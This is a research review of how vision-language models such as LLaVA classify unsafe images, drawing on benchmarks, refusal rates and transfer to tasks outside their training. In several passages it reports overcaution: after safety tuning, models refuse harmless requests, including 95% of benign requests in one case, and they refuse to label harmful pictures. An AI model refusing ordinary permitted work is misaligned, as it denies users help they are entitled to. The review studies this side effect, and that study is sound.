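A refusal is a decision about whether to do what the user asks. Recognising harmful content is a judgement about the content itself, and the two can call for different responses:

| Request | Picture | Should the model refuse? | Correct label for the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this meme hateful?" | A hateful meme | No | Hateful |
| "Write a hateful caption for this." | An ordinary family portrait | Yes | Not hateful |

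A model trained to answer everything could label both pictures correctly and still write the caption, while one that refuses whenever it encounters a slur could decline the second request without understanding memes.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this separation in text-only chat models (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*). They recorded a model's internal vector h at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that follow the request. At the first point, the vectors for harmful requests grouped together, even when the model went on to answer them. At the second, the vectors grouped by whether the model would answer or refuse.

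The researchers then calculated a "harmfulness direction" at the first point:

v = (mean of h for harmful requests) − (mean of h for harmless requests)

Adding a multiple of v, the harmfulness direction, to the vectors for a harmless request makes the rest of the network process the request as more harmful. An experiment compared this with the effect of a separately calculated refusal direction. Each harmless request was followed by a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Moving the vectors along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

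The second result is less conclusive, because the model may have written "No" to begin a refusal rather than because it still judged the request harmless. The first result doesn't have this problem, since a greater tendency to refuse would not explain "Certainly". *HARC* (2026) also found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five families of language models.

Zhao and colleagues also tested fine-tuning that made models accept harmful requests, and the models' internal signal of harmfulness remained largely unchanged. LLaVA's lower refusal rate therefore does not prove that visual training erased what Vicuna had learned about harm. But these were text models, and visual training changes the weights in other ways, so a separate test is needed to show whether LLaVA can use what Vicuna learned when the harm is in a picture.

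### How refusal training can affect labels

The two abilities can still interfere with each other, because a model has to answer to give a label. Li and colleagues paired harmful images with unrelated, harmless questions. Nine of the ten models refused between 3.5% and 25.4% of these, and the tenth refused 41.6%. Without an image, no model refused more than 6.1% of the questions. Models may likewise refuse a harmless request to label a harmful picture.

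Suppose that a test set has 100 unsafe images, and a model refuses to label 25 of them, correctly labels 60 as unsafe and calls the other 15 safe. Its recall depends on how the researchers treat the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Recall |
|---|---|
| Count them as missed | 60% |
| Leave them out | 60 ÷ 75 = 80% |
| Count them as "unsafe" | 85% |

Counting refusals as "unsafe" may suit a platform that sends refused images to a human moderator, but it makes every refusal on a safe image a false alarm. A study should report refusals separately and state how it scored them.

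Further safety training can make the problem much worse. Lee and colleagues took their visually trained Llama-2-Chat model and tuned it on VLGuard, a dataset that Zong and colleagues built to train vision-language models to reject unsafe instructions and images. Accuracy on MME, whose questions require a "yes" or "no", fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the model can hardly ever have answered "yes" or "no". Its scores on two multiple-choice tests fell by only three to five points, which suggests it could still interpret the images. When the researchers mixed VLGuard into visual instruction tuning instead, the MME score stayed at 61.2%.

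*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Rong et al., 2026) reports a similar side effect in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which refused 21% of harmless requests before VLGuard training and 95% after.

The form of the answer also affects how often a model refuses. On one set of unsafe requests in the same paper, a model refused 45.7% when it had to answer in words, but only 4.9% when it had to mark a place in the image. A request for a one-word label might therefore produce fewer refusals than a request for a description. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) notes that when a harmless task comes with a harmful picture, copying out or describing the harmful text spreads it further, and a one-word label avoids this too.

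However, a refusal can be mistaken for a short label. When asked "Is this picture harmful?", a model inclined to refuse may begin with "No", which the scoring software counts as "safe". Asking for "safe" or "unsafe" instead would avoid the ambiguous "No".

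## Which tasks outside its training LLaVA can do

None of LLaVA-1.5's ten data sources covers labelling harmful pictures, but its results on ordinary tasks give some idea of what it can do without specific training. A new task may require an unfamiliar answer format, another language, a new combination of skills or new visual knowledge, and the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

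### What counts as a new task

The first LLaVA was trained on questions from ScienceQA, so its high score on that benchmark is not evidence of transfer. LLaVA-1.5's training data leaves ScienceQA out, and Liu and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model scores 66.8% and the 13-billion-parameter model 71.6% on the questions with a picture. LLaVA-OneVision's training data includes 5,000 ScienceQA examples, and its 7-billion-parameter model scores 96.0%.

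Even for LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA was only partly new. A-OKVQA had already taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, and Vicuna could supply much of the science. *Concepts or Skills?* (2025) distinguishes the skills a task requires from the concepts in its pictures, and a task can be new in either. For LLaVA, deciding whether a picture of a knife breaks a safety policy involves a familiar concept but requires a new skill.

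*Explanatory Instructions* (2024) points out that, like text dialogue, many visual tasks have no clear boundaries, so it is hard to tell whether a training set already contains them. Its experiments therefore separate unseen instructions from unseen tasks.

### Answer formats

LLaVA-1.5's clearest success with a new format is on unanswerable VizWiz questions, where its accuracy rose from 11.1% to 67.8% with a prompt that supplied the word "Unanswerable". The model still had to judge when to use the word. However, always replying "Unanswerable" would score 100% on these questions, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often LLaVA-1.5 gave this reply to questions that did have an answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from overusing the word.

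In another test, the first LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 were shown a beach, told to point out any factual errors in the question, and asked what was happening in the desert. The first LLaVA described the beach and placed it in a desert. LLaVA-1.5 answered that there were no deserts in the image.

In other examples, LLaVA-1.5 returned the details of a driving licence in JSON, a structured data format, with a few errors, and filled in a template for an image generator's prompt. Vicuna had probably been trained on similar requests in its ShareGPT conversations, so the new part was applying them to a picture. These are single examples. Shiono and colleagues' tests with arbitrary labels suggest that visual training can weaken the ability to follow such requests.

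### Languages

All of LLaVA-1.5's visual instructions are in English, but it can answer questions in Chinese. Liu and colleagues compared several models on MMBench and its Chinese translation:

| Model | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First LLaVA, 7B | 38.7 | 36.4 | −2.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 64.3 | 58.3 | −6.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 67.7 | 63.6 | −4.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, 7B | 60.6 | 56.7 | −3.9 |
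| InstructBLIP, 8B | 36.0 | 23.7 | −12.3 |

The researchers emphasise that the larger LLaVA-1.5 beat Qwen-VL-Chat, which was trained on Chinese instructions about images. When their language models are the same size, LLaVA-1.5 leads by only 1.6 points, though this is still a good result for a model with no such training.

"Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning" attributes LLaVA-1.5's transfer to other languages partly to the multilingual ShareGPT conversations in its training mixture. These can't be the only source, because the first LLaVA's visual training didn't include them and its score also fell little in Chinese, although from a much lower level. Its backbone, Vicuna, had already learned from ShareGPT before visual training. A multilingual backbone is not enough either, since InstructBLIP also uses Vicuna and its score fell 12.3 points in Chinese.

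MMBench requires only a letter as the answer, so it tests reading Chinese but not writing it. To test writing, Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA in Spanish, Japanese and Korean what a visitor to a lakeside pier should be careful about. The Spanish and Japanese answers were sensible. The Korean answer repeatedly used the word for "object" instead of "water". For example, it warned visitors not to jump from the pier into the "object". The researchers suggest adding more data in the weaker languages.

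### Combinations of skills

LLaVA-1.5 learned to write at length mainly from text, and to recognise many details from questions with short answers. Liu and colleagues found that it could combine these skills. When they asked for a travel blog about a photograph of a beach in Hawaii, it wrote a longer and more detailed post than the first LLaVA. They also described the post as better grounded in the picture, but this is doubtful because much of the detail, such as a museum tour and a snorkelling trip, could not have come from one photograph.

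They also report a failure that matters more for moderation. The model may correctly state an object's colour or another attribute when asked, but get it wrong in a long description of the whole picture. So even when the model answers a question correctly, it may not use that information in another task.

Skills learned only from text can carry over to pictures. In *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text-only instructions and image captions, with no instructions about images. At test time, their method combines the model's internal representations of the text and the image. The model matched or beat the best earlier results on several tests of visual reasoning and instruction following, with less training data. This is stronger evidence than the travel blog, but LLaVA doesn't combine representations in this way.

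Structured text skills seem to matter most. In their comparison of 34 backbones, Li and colleagues calculated how much each text benchmark contributed to the text score that best predicted visual results. Matching brackets, working out the shapes of matrices, and science and mathematics knowledge had positive weights, while recognising verb tenses had a weight near zero. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that code, mathematics and science text improve visual reasoning. But the weights are associations across whole models, so they don't show that training a model to match brackets would improve its vision.

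Later LLaVA papers contain many examples of combined skills. The model in *LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave* (2024) explained what was funny across several images, although its training on sets of images did not include humour. It also wrote a Twitter post about a video, after being trained to write posts about sets of images and to answer questions about videos.

In the LLaVA-OneVision paper, Li and colleagues present nine kinds of transfer, some of them with errors. One example requires the model to take an angle and a radius from a diagram and a price from a separate table, then calculate the cost of insuring a house. The model chose the right formula:

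area = (40 ÷ 360) × π × 11² ≈ 42.24

At $63 per unit of area, the correct cost is about $2,661. The model gave an area of 38.01 and a cost of $2,386.03, so both of its calculations were wrong. In another example, the user describes a video with four camera views of a car, and the model answers that there are six. The model can therefore combine information from different sources and still get the answer wrong. Selected examples like these can't show how often it succeeds.

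### Many tasks, then a little chat data

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Flan*, tested whether training on many different tasks produces a better general model. They turned academic datasets into 187 tasks, each with a written instruction and up to 10,000 examples. The tasks include identifying birds and yoga poses, reading charts and answering questions about medical scans. The answers come from human labels rather than GPT-4.

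The researchers took a LLaVA model with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna backbone straight after the alignment stage. They trained it on all 1.66 million examples, then briefly on 1,000 of the examples that GPT-4 had written for the first LLaVA:

| Training | MMBench | MME | POPE | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment stage only | 45.0 | 936.3 | 51.9 | Not reported | 32.4 |
| 187 tasks | 69.8 | 1,537.8 | 85.9 | 33.4 | 38.5 |
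| 187 tasks, then 1,000 chat examples | 67.6 | 1,490.6 | 86.1 | 38.0 | 78.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5's mixture | 66.7 | 1,531.3 | 83.6 | 35.4 | 70.7 |

The 1,000 chat examples doubled the LLaVA-Bench score, while the MMBench score fell by 2.2 points. Such a small set is unlikely to have taught the model much about pictures. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's examples mainly change the style of the answers. The 187 tasks had trained the model to reply in a few words, and GPT-4, which grades LLaVA-Bench, gives higher scores to long, detailed answers.

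The MM-Vet result complicates this explanation, because GPT-4 also marks that test, but for correctness, and the score rose by 4.6 points. A model that replies in one or two words may leave out things it has recognised, so changing its style can reveal an ability as well as make its answers more pleasant to read.

The order of training also matters. When the researchers mixed the 1,000 chat examples into the 187 tasks instead of adding them at the end, the model scored 52.7 on LLaVA-Bench. Mixing in all 158,000 examples raised the score to 63.9, still below the 78.3 from adding 1,000 at the end. More chat data also made the models more likely to answer "yes" when asked about absent objects, a tendency the first LLaVA also had.

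### More tasks or more examples

To separate the number of tasks from the amount of data, Xu and colleagues trained models on roughly equal totals:

| Training data | MME | MMBench | MMMU (university subjects) | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks with 10,000 examples each | 723.9 | 58.3 | 32.6 | 81.0 |
| 187 tasks with 500 examples each | 1,314.3 | 58.8 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| 20 tasks with 10,000 examples each | 897.3 | 58.8 | 31.8 | 83.4 |
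| 187 tasks with 1,000 examples each | 1,373.5 | 63.5 | 33.7 | 83.6 |

More tasks gave better results in every column, even though the versions with 187 tasks had slightly fewer examples. But the gains varied greatly. In the first pair, the MME score nearly doubled while MMBench rose by half a point. A general improvement in vision should have raised both. MME accepts only "yes" or "no" as answers, so the larger set of tasks may have helped mostly by including more yes-or-no questions.

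A larger collection of training tasks is also more likely to include something close to the test. Vision-Flan includes ScienceQA and VizWiz, along with datasets of handwritten digits and small, low-resolution pictures. The model trained on all 187 tasks averaged 87.2 on four simple image-classification tests, against 73.3 for LLaVA-1.5. Some of those tests closely resemble the digit and low-resolution picture datasets, so the higher score is weak evidence that the model had gained visual knowledge beyond its training.

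Vision-Flan's list of datasets includes one on explaining memes but none that labels content as hateful or violent. The 186,000 Vision-Flan examples in LLaVA-OneVision's training mixture therefore probably add no labels for harm to those in its 8,500 hateful-meme examples.

### Where the new abilities are stored

Xu and colleagues repeated the training on the 187 tasks with different parts of the model frozen:

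| Parts trained | MMBench | MME | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.0 | 936.3 | 51.9 |
| Connector only | 52.4 | 1,107.3 | 83.3 |
| Backbone only | 69.2 | 1,495.5 | 85.6 |
| Both | 69.8 | 1,537.8 | 85.9 |

Training the backbone alone produced 98% of the full gain on MMBench. The researchers conclude that the connector learned most of what it needed in the alignment stage, and that visual instruction tuning mainly teaches the backbone to interpret the visual tokens. The fully trained model kept at least 91% of its score on each of these tests when they put the original connector back.

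On POPE, by contrast, training only the connector produced 92% of the gain. Questions about whether an object is present seem to need little change in the backbone, far less than MMBench's wider range of questions. The backbone has hundreds of times more weights than the connector, so it may simply have had more capacity to learn the tasks.

In a further experiment, they replaced the trained Vicuna with Llama-2-Chat, which had never processed images:

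| Model trained on 187 tasks | MMBench | MME | POPE | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With its own backbone | 69.8 | 1,537.8 | 85.9 | 38.5 |
| With Llama-2-Chat | 47.2 | 852.6 | 66.1 | 69.9 |

The MMBench score fell almost to the level of a model without visual instruction tuning, so most of what LLaVA had learned from the 187 tasks must have been in Vicuna's weights. But the LLaVA-Bench score rose by 31 points, even though Llama-2-Chat interpreted the pictures less well. The score presumably rose because Llama-2-Chat wrote long answers, which the judge rates higher. A high LLaVA-Bench score is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise what a picture contains, harmful or not.

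The connector can work with more than one backbone. When the researchers trained only the connector on the 187 tasks and then switched from Vicuna to Llama-2-Chat, the MME score fell by 1% and the POPE score fell from 83.3 to 80.9. Both backbones come from Llama-2, which probably explains why they can use the same visual tokens.

### From images to video

LLaVA-OneVision offers a larger test of transfer, because the first phase of its visual instruction tuning contains no video. Li and colleagues tested the model after this phase and again after the second, which adds videos and sets of images. These are results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

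| Test | Trained on images only | After the second phase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 61.6 | 79.4 | 17.8 |
| EgoSchema (first-person video) | 52.9 | 60.1 | 7.2 |
| SEED-Bench, video part | 51.1 | 56.9 | 5.8 |
| MVBench | 51.2 | 56.7 | 5.5 |
| MLVU (long video) | 60.2 | 64.7 | 4.5 |
| Video-MME, without subtitles | 55.0 | 58.2 | 3.2 |
| Perception Test | 54.9 | 57.1 | 2.2 |
| LongVideoBench | 54.3 | 56.4 | 2.1 |

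The image-only model scored close to the final one on most of these tests. On Video-MME, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, the model was 30 points above chance before it had trained on any video and 33 points above afterwards. The largest gain by far was on NExT-QA, whose own training questions are in the second phase. Video training lowered the EgoSchema score of the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, from 33.1 to 26.8.

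The way LLaVA-OneVision represents images makes this transfer easier. A large picture, cut into tiles, gives the backbone up to 7,290 visual tokens, and a 32-frame video, at 196 tokens per frame, gives 6,272. Both reach the backbone as a long series of separately encoded views. Li and colleagues chose similar lengths to help abilities carry over from images to video, but they did not extensively test each part of the design.

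Some video questions can also be answered from a single frame. Li and colleagues note that this is often true of ActivityNet-QA. In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues gave their model only the middle frame of each SEED-Bench video, and the 13-billion-parameter version answered 42.7% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The image-only OneVision model's scores therefore show that it can use information from individual frames, but not how well it follows events over time.

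The second phase also improved results on tasks it did not include. On MuirBench, which has twelve kinds of question about sets of images, the score rose from 32.7 to 41.8. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it rose from 45.6 to 48.2. These gains are much smaller than the 31-point gain on finding the differences between two pictures, a task the training data did include.

### Holding out a whole type of task

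The strictest way to test transfer is to leave every example of one type of task out of training and then test the model on that type. The original LLaVA paper includes a small experiment of this kind. A version trained only on conversations achieved 70% of the full model's gain from instruction tuning on descriptions and 85% of its gain on reasoning. But GPT-4 wrote both the training and test questions about similar photographs, so the task types were not very different.

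*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with training instructions in four groups: basic properties, position and text, viewpoint, and reasoning about change. The researchers left out each group in turn and report that their model, LIVE, could still follow instructions of the missing type. In separate retrieval tests on specific visual details, LIVE did better than standard image encoders but scored 23 to 41 points lower than a reference system based on Gemini.

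Unlike LLaVA, LIVE feeds its instructions into the vision encoder, which could affect this result. The instructions change which parts of the picture the encoder focuses on. LLaVA's encoder processes the picture without the question, so it can't adapt its features to a new type of question.

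## Judging unsafe images without training on harm

LLaVA-1.5 was not trained on labelled harmful images, but its encoder and backbone may contain relevant knowledge from their earlier training. Tests on unsafe images show how much of this knowledge the model can use.

### Ten thousand images in eleven categories

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 and seven other classifiers. They took 11 categories of unsafe content from OpenAI's rules for its image generator DALL·E and searched for matching pictures with 158 keywords. About half the final set came from LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Two of the researchers labelled each image, and a third also labelled it when they disagreed. They discarded images they could not judge, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones.

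The labels are uncertain, because the annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.47. This statistic corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators had three options: safe, unsafe and not applicable. Given how often each was the final label, chance agreement would be about 37%, so a kappa of 0.47 means they agreed roughly two-thirds of the time. Some of the disagreements probably concerned images they later discarded. The rest limit how high a classifier can score, since it can't match labels that people disagree on.

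### Turning answers into labels

Each model received three prompts. The first told it to classify the image as safe or unsafe, without defining "unsafe". The second added a definition of the category, such as hateful symbols and negative stereotypes for hate. The third also told the model to forget its own definition and use the one provided.

The models sometimes replied in long sentences, and a search for the word "unsafe" would misread a reply such as "the image is not considered unsafe". The researchers therefore fine-tuned a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain. Some replies were uncertain because they gave no verdict, as when InstructBLIP sometimes only described the picture. Uncertain replies made up about 0.1% of the total, and the researchers labelled them at random. They counted refusals as "unsafe" and took the majority verdict from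 the three prompts.

The definitions specified which kind of harm to look for, a hint that a moderation system would not have. They clearly improved GPT-4V's F1, which was 0.61 with the plain prompt, 0.68 with the definition and 0.71 with the instruction to forget its own definition.

### Results by category

The table compares the three vision-language models with two older classifiers built on CLIP. Q16 compares an image's CLIP vector with two text vectors, which its developers adjusted using images with moral ratings. MultiHeaded has five small classifiers on top of CLIP's features. Both were trained on labelled images, unlike LLaVA. A dash means the classifier does not cover the category.

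| Category | LLaVA-1.5 7B | InstructBLIP 7B | GPT-4V | Q16 | MultiHeaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 0.800 | 0.697 | 0.839 | 0.784 | 0.749 |
| Sexual | 0.780 | 0.777 | 0.847 | – | 0.757 |
| Self-harm | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.590 | 0.483 | – |
| Health | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.492 | 0.498 | – |
| Violence | 0.550 | 0.615 | 0.738 | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Illegal activity | 0.519 | 0.687 | 0.780 | 0.571 | – |
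| Deception | 0.332 | 0.506 | 0.673 | 0.652 | – |
| Political | 0.266 | 0.660 | 0.780 | 0.482 | 0.600 |
| Hate | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.423 | 0.533 | 0.292 |
| Harassment | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.681 | 0.475 | – |
| Spam | 0.054 | 0.490 | 0.537 | – | – |
| Overall | 0.549 | 0.559 | 0.709 | – | – |

LLaVA did nearly as well on sexual images as the best specialised filter, which is built into the image generator Stable Diffusion and scored 0.785. But LLaVA's overall F1 is poor. Both LLaVA and InstructBLIP scored below 0.570, the F1 a classifier would get on this dataset by always answering "unsafe" (39.9% precision and 100% recall). This doesn't prove that they had no skill, because low recall alone can produce a low F1.

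### Which step fails

LLaVA does best on shocking and sexual images, probably because the harm is visible and most people would call them unsafe without reading a policy. An advertisement is also easy to recognise, but few people would call it unsafe unless a policy classed it that way. LLaVA's score of 0.054 on spam suggests that it failed to apply the definition in the prompt. In political images and harassment, the objects in the picture may be ordinary, and the model has to interpret them as well as recognise them.

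GPT-4V's errors on hate were mostly false alarms. It missed 14.4% of the hateful images but flagged 42.5% of the safe ones. Together with its F1, these rates imply that only about 16% of the images in this category were hateful, so even a moderate false-alarm rate reduces precision sharply. The safe images had turned up in searches for hateful keywords, so GPT-4V may have recognised the subject without working out whether the picture promoted hate. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images but flagged only 16.6% of the safe ones.

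Both classifiers missed the same 58 hateful images, some of which showed swastika tattoos or an antisemitic cartoon figure. It is unclear whether the models failed to detect the symbols or detected them but did not connect them with their meaning.

Picture style also affects accuracy. The Stable Diffusion filter's F1 fell from 0.833 on real sexual images to 0.727 on AI-generated ones. Qu and colleagues found that such filters often missed nudity in an artistic style and unsafe pictures arranged in a grid. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), the same filter agreed with human labels on only 59.0% of 400 generated images, compared with 89.2% for a current moderation service. LLaVA's F1 was instead higher on generated images (0.634) than on real ones (0.426), though about a third of that gap could come from the larger share of unsafe pictures in the generated half.

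### Changing only what makes an image unsafe

Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYPAIRS*, built a test that removes many of these ambiguities. They started with unsafe images from the dataset behind LLaVAGuard, where each image comes with a policy and a written reason for its label. GPT-4o turned the reason into a short editing instruction, such as replacing a child's cigarette with a pencil, and an image editor carried it out. GPT-4o then answered concrete yes-or-no questions to check that the edit had changed what it should and nothing else. This check ruled out 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the remainder by hand. This left 1,510 pairs, each with an unsafe original and a safe edited version.

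The prompt included a policy with nine categories of harm and the exceptions to each. The self-harm rule, for example, bans content that could encourage people to hurt themselves but allows educational material. When judging the photograph of a bleeding arm, the model would have both the rule and the exception in its prompt. The researchers based the score only on the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so a long or evasive reply could not affect it.

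| Model | Accuracy | Unsafe images flagged | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.0% | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 69.9% | 61.7% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 67.1% | 43.6% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.0% | 47.0% | 13.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 64.3% | 37.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.2% | 37.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 39.2% | 13.0% |
| InternVL3 14B | 57.9% | 20.9% | 5.1% |

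Because half of the images are safe, the last column can be calculated from the other two, and accuracy here equals balanced accuracy. On the original LLaVAGuard images, no model passed 76% either. Gemma 3 4B again scored highest, at 75.3%.

LLaVA-1.5 flagged unsafe images more than four times as often as safe ones, so it has some ability to tell them apart. But its ordinary F1 would be only 57%, below the 66.7% that always answering "unsafe" would score. It could therefore have a similar ability on UnsafeBench despite its low F1 there.

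In each of the three families with two sizes, the smaller model did better. The larger models flagged far fewer unsafe images, but also fewer safe ones. Much of the difference may therefore come from how readily a model answers "unsafe" rather than how well it distinguishes unsafe images from safe ones.

### LLaVA's mistakes on pairs

A model can go wrong on a pair in three ways. It can call both images safe, call both unsafe, or get the labels the wrong way round. LLaVA-1.5's recall and false-alarm rate limit how often each can have happened:

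| LLaVA-1.5's answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both images right | 34–44% |
| Both called safe | 47–56% |
| Both called unsafe | 0–9% |
| Labels the wrong way round | 0–9% |

Calling both images safe was also the most common error across the models tested. A model that makes this error either missed the deciding detail or did not count it as a violation.

Helbling and colleagues found evidence that LLaVA sometimes fails to detect the difference between paired images. They measured how similar the CLIP encoder's features were for the two images in each pair, and LLaVA made more errors on pairs with higher similarity. If the encoder produces almost the same features for a cigarette and a pencil, the language model has little information to tell them apart. This is only an association, though, because pairs that look alike may also differ in ways that are hard to interpret.

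The test also has weaknesses. Every safe image, but no unsafe one, has been edited, so a trained classifier could learn to detect editing instead of harm. Some labels may also be wrong. One example in the instructions to GPT-4o describes a masked attacker with a knife cornering a man, and the suggested edit replaces the knife with a baseball bat, which would still make the picture violent to most people.

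### Why pairs expose guessing

With single images, a model can do well by judging the general scene. Guns appear more often in violent pictures than in harmless ones, so flagging every gun gives a respectable score. In a pair, the scene is the same on both sides and gives no clue to the answer:

| Strategy | Accuracy on images | Pairs completely right |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "safe" | 50% | 0% |
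| Judge only the general scene | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin for each image | 50% | 25% |

*GuardianBench* (2026) has 1,512 pairs in which a robot receives a safe and an unsafe instruction in the same scene. GPT-5.2 approved 96.9% of the safe instructions but caught only 16.8% of the unsafe ones. Its overall accuracy was 56.8%, but it judged both instructions correctly in only 15.7% of the pairs. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) changed unsafe situations into safe ones and checked whether models changed their replies accordingly. The eleven models tested did so in 30.4% to 58.4% of cases.

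### Seeing a hazard but judging it safe

To separate seeing from judging, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, added a factual question to each pair. One pair combines the request "Can I cross now?" with a green or a red traffic light. The models had to say whether the combination was safe and, separately, whether the light was red. There were 60 such pairs:

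| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question right for both images | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Safety verdict right for both images | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, factual question right | 19 | 30 | 12 |

The model answered the factual question about the unsafe image correctly in 61 of the 78 cases where it missed the hazard. Most of these failures therefore came after the first step of recognizing what the image shows.

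However, the factual question names the hazard, so a model might find a red light when asked about it but overlook it when asked only whether crossing is safe. The hazards also depend on both a request and a picture, so the proportion could be different for images that are unsafe by themselves. Still, SafetyPairs has a similar result. It relied on GPT-4o to check whether a cigarette had disappeared, yet GPT-4o missed 61% of the unsafe images when it had to judge them.

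### Newer open models on UnsafeBench

Newer open models of about LLaVA's size have not improved on the 2024 scores for the same images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 52.0 for LLaVA-1.6 7B (another name for LLaVA-NeXT), 56.5 for GLM-4V-9B and 41.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These tests covered nine of the eleven categories and used a different prompt, so small differences from the original results mean little. For comparison, always answering "unsafe" would score about 57 on the full dataset.

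A single prompt may understate what these models can do. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven open models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on UnsafeBench's 2,037 test images and on a second benchmark. They worded the same request in 15 ways and recorded the probability of "unsafe" for each wording. For a given image, the standard deviation of this probability across wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30. Since the image stayed the same, failures of visual recognition can't explain the variation, which must arise when the model interprets the request or chooses a label.

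Averaging the 15 probabilities gave a mean AUROC of 0.731, well above chance. The researchers then used labelled training images to set a threshold that would flag about 5% of safe images. On the UnsafeBench test images, the models flagged 29.7% of the unsafe images and 6.0% of the safe ones. At these rates, only about 12% of the images flagged on a feed with as few unsafe posts as Bluesky's would be unsafe. On the second benchmark, the same threshold flagged 17.4% of safe images.

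### Same image, different policy

A model that applies a fixed standard of harm can still score well when the policy matches that standard. Piao and colleagues tested this with 62 pairs of images under five policies. Under the most permissive policy, every image was safe, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B mislabelled more than half of them and GLM-4V-9B mislabelled all of them. Under the strictest policy, which bans even a kiss, their F1 scores were 70.3 and 73.4. Always answering "unsafe" would score 74.2, because 59% of the images break that policy.

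Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, ran a larger test with 265 images and 2,000 combinations of image and policy. A medical policy might allow nudity that a family platform bans. Nearly every image was safe under some policies and unsafe under others, so recognising its contents was not enough. The last column gives the average share of opposing policy pairs on which the model got both answers right:

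| Model | Accuracy | Policy pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 60.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reasoning before it answers | 67.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| People | 89.0% | Not reported |

Guessing each answer at random would get 25% of the pairs right. Models that scored below that usually gave the same answer whichever policy they received. Nudity and violence were easier for many models than regulated goods, privacy or text in images, which depend on finer details and more precise exceptions.

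### Commercial models and real posts

Results on real posts are better, although text accompanies the pictures and can make the judgement easier. In addition to the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 posts that the platform had already marked as harmful and 1,000 similar ones that it had not. They gave the full policy to two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and two commercial ones, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6:

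| Posts | Share unsafe | F1 of always answering "unsafe" | F1 of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already marked by Bluesky | 83.7% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Similar but unmarked | 34.6% | 0.51 | 0.77–0.83 |
| Random | 2.7% | 0.05 | 0.41–0.60 |

The 0.92 is the weakest evidence of skill, despite looking the most impressive, because so many of the posts are unsafe that a model can reach it while wrongly flagging about two-thirds of the safe ones. The similar but unmarked posts are a better test, since a model that flags everything scores much lower on them. The open models scored 0.81 and 0.77 on those posts, close to the commercial models' 0.83 and 0.79.

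When the prompt contained only short definitions of the labels, the models flagged far more random posts than people did. Adding detailed rules about scope and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. GPT-4V also improved when its prompt included a definition, so some apparently poor judgement comes from missing information about the policy.

The most recent results come from *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of MSSBench, which pairs each request with a safe and an unsafe scene. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 1,061 of 1,200 cases correctly (88.4%), and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.2%. A rule that used only image size labelled 988 correctly (82.3%), matching or beating six of the seven commercial models. The models may not have used image size themselves, but the result makes a score of around 80% on MSSBench weak evidence of understanding. It also shows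 that pairs expose guessing only when their two images differ only in whether the scene is safe.

### How much general training can explain

These tests give no single measure of progress since GPT-4V, because the 2026 tests of commercial models used different images and policies. On *PolicyShiftGuard*'s images, the best commercial model scored 15 points below people. Claude Opus 5.5's result suggests that the newest models may be closer to human performance, but it comes from a benchmark with a known shortcut.

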